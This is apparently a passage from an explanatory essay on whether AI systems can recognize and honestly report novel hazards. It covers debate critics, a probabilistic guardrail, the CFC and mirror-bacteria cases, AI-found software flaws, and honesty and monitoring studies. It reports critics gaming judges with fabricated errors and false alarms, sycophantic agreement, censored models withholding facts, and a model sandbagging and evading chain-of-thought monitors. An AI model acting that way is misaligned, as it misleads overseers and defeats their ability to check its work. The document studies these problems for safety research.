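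In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Some versions of the critic were instructed to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway because attacking was rewarded more. When the judge was weaker, the critic made up quotations and arithmetic errors. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues also found critics winning with spurious objections in a similar experiment.

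If this reward were applied to hazards, the critic would receive it whenever the judge believed that a design was dangerous. The critic could therefore learn to frighten people about harmless designs. A later section covers the harm that such false alarms cause.

Another of their experiments gives a more direct reason for concern. They used the correct answers to train one critic to classify solutions itself and another to persuade the judge of the right verdict. The first learned to classify solutions accurately, which shows that the model had the necessary ability, but the second improved only slowly. A model might likewise recognize that the generator could become a bomb but be unable to convince anyone.

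A critic that believes its own warning might be a little more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive (2025)* found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, in debates on subjective questions where neither the judge nor the debaters had a correct answer to go by. But a model that mistakenly believed the generator was safe would have the same advantage.

### A predictor without goals

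*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a "Scientist AI", which, unlike a debater, would have nothing to win. The system would have two parts. One produces theories that explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain the world, including what people say and do, instead of imitating people or trying to please them.

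The most relevant use of Scientist AI here is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before GPT-N's plans reached the narrator, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that releasing them would cause serious harm. It would withhold the plans if the estimate was above a threshold set by people, so nobody would have to follow an argument or decide which of two debaters was right.

A forecast can change the events it predicts, which could make such a guardrail misleading. If the predictor factored in people heeding its warning, it might correctly forecast that the generator would cause no disaster. The proposal therefore has the predictor forecast what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence on the rest of the world. This is also meant to prevent it from steering events through its answers.

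The predictor's designers expect it to become more accurate and safer with more computing power. They argue that its training would have a single best solution, the correct probability given the data, and that more computation should bring it closer to that solution.

### Three theories about the generator

Suppose the predictor has three theories about the generator, each weighted by how plausible it is given the evidence. All the numbers are invented.

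| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could turn it into a bomb | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Only a well-equipped specialist could | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Any amateur could | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **0.0108** |

The total, 0.0108, is the average probability of harm. If the threshold is 0.01, the guardrail blocks the plans because of the amateur theory, which is the least plausible of the three but contributes about 83% of the estimated risk. A developer who considered only the most plausible theory would estimate the risk at 0.001 and publish the plans.

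A small error can change the result. If the predictor gave the amateur theory a weight of 0.009 and moved the difference to the harmless theory, the total would be 0.0099 and the plans would go online.

### A more cautious rule and its cost

An average can also be far too low. If the amateur theory is true, the real probability of harm is 0.9, not 0.0108. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. A vote could go against the member who is right, so the only way to be sure of not underestimating the risk is to use the committee's highest estimate.

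Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the paper takes plausibility into account. One rule multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the estimate. In the table, this is the amateur theory, so the estimate is 0.9. The paper proves that, with enough independent observations of the same process, this estimate will not be lower than the true risk.

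Real evidence rarely meets that condition, so they have another rule for evidence whose source changes over time. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory it kept.

A badly chosen α can make the "cautious" rule less cautious than the average. The specialist theory has about 9% of the combined weight at its place in the ranking, and the amateur theory has 1%. If α is 0.01, the guardrail keeps all three theories, estimates the risk at 0.9 and blocks the plans. If α is 0.2, it keeps only the harmless theory, estimates the risk at 0.001 and releases the plans.

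The guarantee for this rule holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ*p*,

where *p* is the weight that the true theory had before the predictor saw any evidence. If *p* was 0.01 and the developer will accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α has to be below 0.0005. Novel hazards are surprising, so the true theory may have started with a far smaller weight, and α must then be smaller still. If the predictor never had a theory in which the generator could become a bomb, *p* is zero and there is no guarantee. The predictor can only block a danger that appears in at least one of its theories.

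Lowering α lets in more far-fetched theories, and any of them can block a harmless design. Suppose the predictor assesses an ordinary heater, and three theories with the same weights as before give harm probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.2. The weighted average is about 0.002, so the heater passes a threshold of 0.01, but under the cautious rule the far-fetched third theory blocks it.

The researchers saw this drawback in a simple computer game. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and the game "exploded" and ended if a reward was too high. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves under various guardrails. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were common when α was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. The ordinary average also prevented every explosion if the threshold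 was low enough, and the cautious rule with a middling α was not consistently better, so the experiment supports the cautious rule less strongly than the mathematics does.

A threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk either. According to the paper, an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of an explosion, would have about a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### Who defines harm

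A predictor can't estimate the probability of harm until someone specifies what counts as harm, so it still seems to need the human-made list it was supposed to make unnecessary.

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that the developer doesn't have to write down a safety rule, but does need data containing information about harm. If an instruction is ambiguous, different theories can give it different meanings, and the cautious rule can guard against the worst one. They leave creating such data to future work, and list translating ordinary language into something with a definite probability as an open problem.

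The reply is fairly convincing for the generator. Everyone agrees that mass death is harmful, but the "mass casualties" category didn't help graders because none of them could see how a domestic power plant might cause mass casualties. A good predictor could make that connection without any labelled examples of bombs made from generators. The objection is more serious for slow changes that people might not recognize as harmful, such as the influence of ARC's tiny machines on a person's choices. If the data about harm contains nothing like these changes, the predictor may not count them as harmful.

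### Whether the estimates are honest

A system without goals is not necessarily honest, and the impossibility results of Friedl and colleagues also apply to Scientist AI. A predictor trained on people's judgements of harm could become an evaluation simulator, and it would then give a reassuring forecast for the generator.

Supporters of Scientist AI can answer that the theorem assumes a training method that doesn't favor an honest model over a simulator, whereas their method is supposed to have a single best solution. But a discussion in the 2024 paper shows why having a single best solution isn't enough. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when people record it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If people fail to record a harm, the wrong theory fits better.

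Here the cautious rule has a clear advantage over the average. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and uses the higher risk estimate, so the developer never has to find out which theory is correct. If the theory about actual harm puts the generator's risk at 0.9 and the theory about recorded harm puts it at 0.01, the guardrail uses 0.9. ARC's researchers similarly suggested heeding an alarm from any one of many reporters. But this protection is meant to prevent the first harm that the records would miss. Once harms have gone unrecorded, the correct theory can lose so much weight that the guardrail drops it.

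The proofs also assume that the predictor can calculate the weights exactly. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate them, with some errors. The paper raises the problem of how to stop the AI system that proposes actions from learning to exploit those errors. The errors could be dangerous even if the system didn't intend to exploit them. If GPT-N produced 1,000 generator designs and offered the first one that the guardrail approved, a dangerous design could reach the narrator because the predictor had underestimated its risk.

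## Do models see dangers before experts do?

A reporter, a critic or a predictor can warn people about a novel hazard only if some AI system has recognized it. The best evidence of this ability would be a danger that a model identified after qualified people had examined the same material and missed it. Somebody would also have to confirm the danger independently of the model, because a model that raises enough alarms will sometimes seem to be ahead of the experts.

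The novelty of the danger also matters. A danger is a new instance of a known type if a specialist following an existing checklist would have looked for it. It is a new combination if every part appears on some checklist but nobody had considered the parts together. A new type appears on no checklist, so a specialist could work through all of them and still approve the design. Experts can miss any of the three, but only finding a new type would show that a model had gone beyond the categories people gave it.

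### How late people have been

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators in 1928, and manufacturers later used these gases in spray cans too. The first published warning that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, came in 1974.

Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ4. CFCs Are Invented*, a textbook chapter, describes how Thomas Midgley demonstrated a CFC to Du Pont executives in 1930. Refrigeration companies were then using gases that could poison people or catch fire. Midgley had already tested the compound on mice and birds, and at the demonstration he breathed in its vapor and used it to put out a candle. The compound passed every test because it hardly reacted with anything. That stability later proved harmful because it let CFCs survive long enough to reach the ozone layer.

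The chemist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air on a voyage between Britain and Antarctica, and in 1973 he wrote in *Nature* that they posed "no conceivable hazard." According to Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved*, the discovery of the danger depended on two chance conversations. In the first, Lovelock and a Du Pont chemist compared figures and found that almost all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In the second, during a coffee break at a scientific meeting, the chemist Sherwood Rowland heard about this finding. He thought that sunlight ought to break the gases apart, and his younger colleague Mario Molina set out to learn what became of them.

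Their first calculation suggested that the loss of ozone would be negligible. Then they realized that a chlorine atom from a CFC is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so it can destroy as many as 100,000 more. In the terms used earlier, Midgley's oversight was neglect, while Lovelock's statement and the first calculation were errors.

CFCs were a new type of danger, since no checklist in 1930 covered what would happen to a gas that was so slow to break down. Much of the discovery was reasoning, which a very capable model might have done sooner. Rowland suspected that sunlight would break up the gases before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. But he also needed Lovelock's measurements, and Molina needed experiments, so a model with access only to published work might not have discovered the danger.

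A more recent example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that such bacteria might resist many immune defenses and natural predators, spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in a wide range of species, including people. Two of the 38 authors later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

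Both sides of the dispute about human foresight can cite this case. The specialists best placed to notice the danger had been pursuing the technology that would create it. But they recognized the danger at least a decade before anyone could build the organism, and as far as the two authors know, all research aimed at building one has stopped. This gives Shah and colleagues a strong example of threat modelling done in time.

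The case of mirror bacteria is harder to grade. They are perhaps best described as a new combination of two familiar hazards, fatal infections and invasive species. Nobody has confirmed the danger by making one, and nobody should, because doing so might cause the disaster. Researchers have to test separate parts of the argument instead. Experiments with mirror molecules reportedly already suggest that immune systems don't easily recognize them. A model's warning about a similar hazard might remain well supported but unproven for years.

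### A use that nobody had considered

In 2020, the organizers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, to explain how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. Its researchers, led by Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, had their own software search for poisons instead of medicines. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The molecules included known chemical weapons and new compounds that the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The researchers didn't make any of them.

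King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) covers an account by Urbina and colleagues, who had spent decades using computers to improve health. They wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us," and their training had never required them to consider it.

This case resembles Wentworth's garage example. The company already used toxicity data to steer its software away from harmful side effects, so it had the information needed to find poisons. But nobody had asked for that information, and the software had no way to output it unprompted. People still raised the danger, which was new to the company but familiar to the arms-control specialists who sent the invitation. The case therefore shows how users can overlook a hazard, not how a model can recognize one first.

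No one confirmed that the new molecules were as dangerous as the software predicted. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, partly because enough of them exist already. That objection also bears on whether the hazard is novel, since another nerve agent would still be a known type of weapon, however unusual its structure.

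### Flaws in software

The evidence is much better in software, where people can quickly check a claim by running the program. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, in April 2026. The same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

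Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a program that nearly every major video service relies on, for 16 years. Security researchers test FFmpeg heavily by feeding it millions of random files and watching for crashes, but neither these automatic tests nor anyone who reviewed the code had found the flaw. It was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to exploit.

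So qualified people had the chance to find these flaws. Because nobody knew about them, the model couldn't have learned about them from its training data. Memorization is a concern with older flaws. When the researchers asked Mythos Preview to attack some that were already public, it sometimes referred to published explanations of how to do so.

The researchers gave the model a program and, in effect, asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to test for it and wrote a report. It did nearly all of this without further help. A thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

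A standard tool can tell many genuine flaws from imagined ones automatically. Outside experts also reviewed 198 reports by hand, and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. A larger check followed in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's program to help defenders repair important software, has figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects:

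| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws that it rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical reports that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked reports that described a real flaw | 1,587 |
| Checked reports whose high or critical rating people confirmed | 1,094 |

Independent security firms did most of the checking. About 91% of the reports they and Anthropic examined were genuine, a strong result for flaws that the programs' maintainers had missed. But the model had overrated the severity of 493 real flaws, almost a third of them. The earlier 89% agreement seems to have made its ratings look more accurate than they were. A model can be right that a danger exists and still exaggerate it, and an overseer needs to know how bad the danger is to decide whether to withhold a useful design.

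Other organizations' results support the same conclusion, though most come from the same Anthropic update. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla's fixes are better evidence than a benchmark score, because a company has little reason to fix flaws that aren't real.

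The security company VulnCheck found that, five months into the project, maintainers had fixed only 202 of the findings, 245 had been withdrawn, and just 9.8% had reached a maintainer. If only fixed flaws count as confirmed, the confirmed total is still very small. However, this mainly reflects a shortage of people to check and repair flaws. The low total would be evidence against the model only if maintainers had examined most of its reports and rejected them.

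Some skeptics thought the announcement exaggerated the change. Epoch AI, a research organization that reviewed the public evidence, describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and its release caused no catastrophe. That is a reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but not to doubt that Mythos Preview found flaws people had missed. GPT-5.5's results also suggest that the ability isn't unique to one company's model, as does OpenAI's later GPT-6 Cyber, which found hundreds of previously unknown flaws.

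### Whether any of the flaws was a new type

Carlini and colleagues don't claim to have found a new type of hazard. They write that there are "only so many classes of vulnerabilities," and that Mythos Preview used techniques that security researchers already understood well. The particular flaws were new, though, and so were some of the ways the model combined them. For example, it combined four flaws in a web browser into a single attack.

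Human experts also mostly reuse known types of attack. Carlini and colleagues think today's attacks have fundamentally the same shape as those of 2006. If the whole profession has rarely found a new type in twenty years, a single model might not find one in a few months either.

The search may also have missed unfamiliar types of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a tool could verify them and partly because the team had long experience with them. They then had another copy of the model discard reports that were not "real and interesting." An unfamiliar type of flaw might not trigger any tool, and the second copy might dismiss it as a mistake. Because the search was not designed to find new types of flaw, their absence from the results is weaker evidence than it first seems.

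The researchers also told Mythos Preview to look for danger, which nobody told GPT-N to do. The results show that a model can overcome experts' errors, but not that it would overcome their neglect by raising a danger during some other task. In an example closer to ordinary work, the model helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic doesn't say whether the bank's staff would have caught the fraud themselves, and this kind of fraud is familiar.

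### Whether the skill would carry over

Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos Preview to find or exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone. This gives some reason to expect progress beyond software, since an ability to recognize dangers in chemistry or engineering might emerge in the same way.

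This ability might also emerge suddenly. When researchers asked Opus 4.6 to exploit a set of Firefox flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Shah and colleagues accept that a single narrow skill could jump, but anyone who had set safeguards by extrapolating from Opus 4.6's score on this test would have been badly unprepared.

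Software, though, is an unusually favorable place to look for hidden dangers, because the model could test each suspicion within minutes and discard the wrong ones. A model reading plans for a fusion generator can't test a suspicion by setting one off, so a theoretical mistake may survive all its later reasoning. Rowland and Molina's first estimate shows that a calculation can go wrong at an apparently minor step, even when the people making it are among the best informed in the world on the question.

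None of the biology and chemistry cases described here is comparable so far. People raised the alarm about mirror bacteria and the drug company's software, and human researchers thought of testing whether DNA screening could detect proteins that AI tools had redesigned. AI systems generated the worrying examples in two of these cases, but no system pointed out the danger to its users in either.

Developers' assessments also suggest that models' ability to recognize dangers before experts do is still limited. Anthropic has judged each of its recent models below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, and its graders found that Mythos 5.2 exaggerated the originality of small changes to existing work. A model that can't judge whether an idea is new will have trouble identifying which of its warnings experts haven't already considered.

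But these thresholds measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon. Recognizing that another person's design is dangerous may be easier, just as a building inspector can spot a weak beam without being able to design the building. There is some evidence for this in software, where Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere Carlini and colleagues looked but almost never managed to exploit one unaided. A model could similarly recognize a novel hazard while remaining well below a weapons threshold.

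### How much a missing case should count

Even if no confirmed case exists in public, that might tell us little about what models can recognize. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that current models can recognize a new type of biological hazard. Let *v* be the probability that, if they can, a confirmed case would have become public by now. If no case has appeared, the chance that models have the ability falls to

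(1 − *v*)/(2 − *v*).

The absence of a case cuts the chance from 50% to about 17% if *v* is 0.8, but only to about 47% if *v* is 0.1. The lower value of *v* seems more realistic for biology, because confirmation can require long or dangerous experiments, safeguards block many of the relevant questions, and anyone who confirmed such a hazard would have good reason not to publish it. In software, *v* should be higher because checking is quick, though nobody designed the Mythos search to find new types.

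The opposite mistake is to treat a worrying prediction as a discovery. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University who commented on Urbina and colleagues' work for Scientific American, pointed out that earlier weapons programs had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory might not be possible in practice. A molecule predicted to be toxic may be impossible to make or may break down before it harms anyone. Similarly, a model's warning that a generator could become a bomb might rest on a reaction that no engineer could produce. If nobody tries to confirm the warnings, a model that predicts many impossible dangers will seem better at finding hazards than one that reports only the real ones.

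A more fundamental objection is that finding thousands of flaws of known types isn't the same as discovering a new type. Someone looking for known types has a description of what to look for and a way to recognize success, while discovering a new type requires noticing that a harmless-looking fact matters. A model could be better than people at finding known types mostly because computing is cheap and it can read every file in a program without tiring, whereas a person gets tired after a few.

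The history of CFCs blurs this distinction. Rowland and Molina arrived at a new type of hazard by combining a measurement of how long the gases lasted with an idea about sunlight and some chemistry, none of which was alarming by itself. A model that has read widely is well placed to combine ordinary facts in this way, and Mythos Preview's browser attack shows that a model can already turn several minor weaknesses into a serious attack. But in that case the model was looking for an attack, which gave it a reason to put the weaknesses together.

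### A test that would settle it

Researchers could start with historical cases. They could train a model only on text written before 1974, then ask it to review CFCs along with several hundred other chemicals in use at the time. A warning about the ozone layer would be impressive if the model did not also wrongly predict a catastrophe for every other chemical on the list. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model would have learned from much less text than current models do. The researchers would also have to keep later knowledge out of the training data and their questions.

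A test on new designs would be more convincing. Specialists and a model would separately review the same plans, without being told what danger to look for, and record their conclusions before anyone built the devices. The model's record need not make the hazard public. When Carlini and colleagues couldn't yet disclose a vulnerability, they published a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone check later that the report existed when the code was published.

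Suppose specialists approve 1,000 designs, five of which are dangerous, and the model objects to 20. If it had chosen those 20 at random, it would have caught an average of 0.1 dangerous designs. If later experiments confirmed three of its objections, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, even though the other 17 were false alarms. The testers would also have to investigate a sample of the designs the model approved to estimate how many dangers it had missed.

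One clear case would show that models can recognize dangers before experts do. Specialists would have examined a complete design and approved it, a model would then raise a new type of danger in it during an ordinary task, and an independent experiment would confirm the danger. If specialists instead kept finding such dangers in designs that models had approved, and the reverse never happened, people would still be the better judges of what is dangerous.

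## Does honesty learned on checkable questions extend to uncheckable ones?

A model that recognized the danger in the garage generator would still have to report it, and developers can directly reward honest answers only to questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about weather reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, which the AI may be able to work out from the other measurements. Its developers can only hope that honesty about temperature carries over to sunshine.

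To test this hope, an experimenter would need a record of the sunshine that the developers never saw during training. Every study described below relies on a similar arrangement, in which the experimenters know the answers but withhold them from whoever plays the overseer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) explains that experimenters would have nothing to score the answers against if they used questions that defeat human experts. Nobody has a hidden record for a novel hazard, so these studies are informative only to the extent that an overseer denied the answers resembles one facing a question no human can answer.

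### Learning from a teacher who makes mistakes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an early experiment, Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a weak one. The weak model stood in for people, who may one day have to train models that know more than they do. According to the summary in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the strong model corrected some of the weak model's mistakes but not all, and it did better if it was first trained on related unlabeled material.

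A possible explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. If a model already understands a subject, reporting the truth may be a simpler rule than reproducing the truth plus a weak teacher's scattered errors, and training would then favor the honest reporter over the evaluation simulator. But some errors follow simple rules, such as agreeing with the user, and models readily learn those rules.

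Mallen and colleagues built errors into small language models by fine-tuning 96 versions of them on true-or-false questions. The models learned to give the right answer when the name Alice appeared with a question. When the name was Bob, they learned to make a plausible mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high.

The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions, and the key test was on Bob's hardest ones. A probe could fit the training questions equally well by tracking the truth or by tracking the answer the model was about to give. In the test, the probes mostly tracked the truth. The best method recovered 75% of the performance gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers.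 Given a true statement and a false one, it would rate the true one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the probe trained on Bob's answers and 87% for the one trained on correct answers.

Two rules had the same training score, and the probes tended to learn the honest one. This is evidence against the indifference that Friedl and colleagues assume in their theorem. But Bob's mistakes were much cruder than those of a careful expert. The models were also learning to answer correctly for Alice, so keeping track of the truth helped them in training.

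Knowing which questions to trust also helped. Two of the methods use no labels and search for an internal pattern that changes when a statement changes from true to false. Both recovered 54% of the gap when they searched only Alice's easy questions, but 15% and 36% when they searched all the questions, including Bob's. An overseer worried about novel hazards wouldn't know which of the graders' verdicts to leave out.

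### Asking for a better evaluator

The previous results suggest that systematic mistakes are the hardest to remove. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a description of the evaluator, including its faults, to each training example, so that the developer can later ask the model for the answer a better evaluator would want.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama model to write political articles using examples with four kinds of slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They labeled each example with its slant and later asked for unbiased articles, which the training data did not contain. The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels and 49.4% for one trained with the labels shuffled. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little less than half of the drop.

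The other experiment tested flattery. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label told the model how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers set the label to zero, meaning the evaluator couldn't be flattered. False agreement fell from 47.9% without labels to 21.6% with them, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%.

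The model learned to follow the label in six of the nine training runs behind those averages, but continued to flatter the user in the other three. The researchers could tell the runs apart because they knew the answers to the sums. A developer asking about novel hazards would not have the answers, and might deploy a model from a failed run.

The reward rule also made this test easier than the real problem. Whenever *s* was below 1, correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing. So some evaluators in training already rewarded the right answer, and the model only had to extend that pattern. With the generator, no evaluator in training would reward a warning, so the model would have to generalize much further than it did in the addition experiment.

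### Facts that models know but withhold

Mallen and colleagues taught their models to give wrong answers, and such artificial behavior may be unusually easy to undo. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Chinese developers train models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, which shows that they know these facts. A reader who has only the censored model to rely on stands in for an ignorant overseer.

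The researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 censored topics, kept the 100 that one Qwen3 model answered least accurately, and used 90 of those for the main test. An uncensored model supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain. They then tried several ways of getting two Qwen3 models to state those facts without giving the models any new information about the sensitive topics.

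| Method | What the researchers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty training | Fine-tuned the model to be honest about unrelated subjects | Among the best, with by far the most facts from the smaller model |
| Examples | Put 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | Among the best on both models |
| Plain text completion | Dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "unbiased AI" was about to answer | Among the best, with long answers full of facts |
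| Starting the reply | Wrote the opening words of the model's answer | More facts and fewer refusals, but more false claims from the smaller model |
| Changing internals | Removed a pattern linked to refusal, or pushed activations towards honesty | Less reliable than the best methods |
| Instructions | Told the model to be honest or neutral | Very different effects on the two models |
| Continuing as the user | Had the model write the user's next message | Worse than asking normally |

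Honesty training had its largest effect on the smaller model. The model answered each question ten times, and the share of facts it stated more often than it contradicted rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples never mentioned the censored topics, so the facts must have come from the model's own knowledge. This result is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that honesty taught on some questions can extend to very different ones.

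Greater honesty may not explain all of the improvement, though. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat also made the answers more truthful, and filling the prompt with unrelated conversations worked almost as well as filling it with truthful examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by making it harder for the model to hide information. Such methods would help if developers had trained GPT-N to keep quiet about bombs, but they would have no concealment to disrupt if GPT-N just had no reason to mention them.

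The results also held for larger models. DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and a much bigger Qwen model all initially scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty, and examples and plain text completion each raised those scores considerably. No method eliminated false answers. The "unbiased AI" in the completion method is a character that the model plays. *Split Personality Training* (2026) develops a similar idea by training a second persona that can use the model's internal state to reveal information the model has.

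Detecting false answers was easier than preventing them. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as though another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, the censored model judged it almost as well as an uncensored one. Asking it to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes trained on 306 pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did about as well as asking the smaller model, but worse than asking the larger one. The researchers excluded answers they couldn't clearly classify as truthful or untruthful, so accuracy in everyday use would probably be lower.

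An overseer could run the same test on the generator, GPT-N, by giving it an anonymous report that the design is safe and asking whether the report is right. This would take almost no effort. The test would fail if GPT-N had learned to judge every claim as its graders would, because GPT-N would then approve the report for the same reason it approved the design.

The censored models also differ from GPT-N in where their knowledge came from. They learned about Tiananmen from text people had written, and the researchers knew enough to ask the right questions. GPT-N would have worked out a novel hazard for itself, and nobody would know what to ask about.

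### What a model writes as it reasons

Overseers can sometimes learn what a model knows without asking it, by using other AI systems to monitor its written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that monitoring became harder with Astra. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

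In these tests, the ignorant overseer is a monitor that has to work out from a model's reasoning whether it misbehaved. The experimenters know the answer because they set up the task. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers asked for.

OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and that overall Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which a model can do without writing much down.

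That is only partly reassuring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says the system card, the longer safety report that OpenAI published with the model, reports lower monitorability for most lengths of output. As quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard tests and distinguishes tests that encourage evasion from tests that don't.

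Whether a monitor could spot a novel hazard in a model's written reasoning depends largely on how many steps the reasoning takes. Rowland and Molina needed several steps to connect refrigerator gases with the ozone layer, and a model following a similar chain might have to write some of it down. But if GPT-N could recognize immediately that the generator would make a bomb, it could easily leave that out. The monitor would also have to understand the warning. Anyone would understand "This could destroy a town", but an unfamiliar calculation might look like routine engineering.

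Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same part of the network repeatedly before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. OpenAI said its own findings showed the importance of auditing methods that don't rely on written reasoning.

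### Putting questions to a model's activations

One such method is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator runs the suspect model on some text, copies its activations into the oracle's input, and asks a question in ordinary language. An oracle is similar to the reporter that ARC imagined and has the same problem, which is that it is trained on questions whose answers people can check.

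*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained its oracles on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model had received, others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest asked the oracle to predict nearby words. The paper then tested the oracles on models with secrets. Most of these models came from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which had trained them to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it or refusing to state it.

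In the hardest of these tests, the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. When the secret was a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, so what it learned extended beyond its training. The best method that didn't look inside the model was to write the first words of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and have the model finish it. However, a similar method did badly on the censored Qwen3 models.

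Unlike a novel hazard, these secrets are short and familiar. The investigator knows there is a secret word and asks for it. Karvonen and colleagues also trained each oracle on a copy of the model from before it had the secret. If a model worked out a hazard during ordinary training, its developer might have no copy from before that point.

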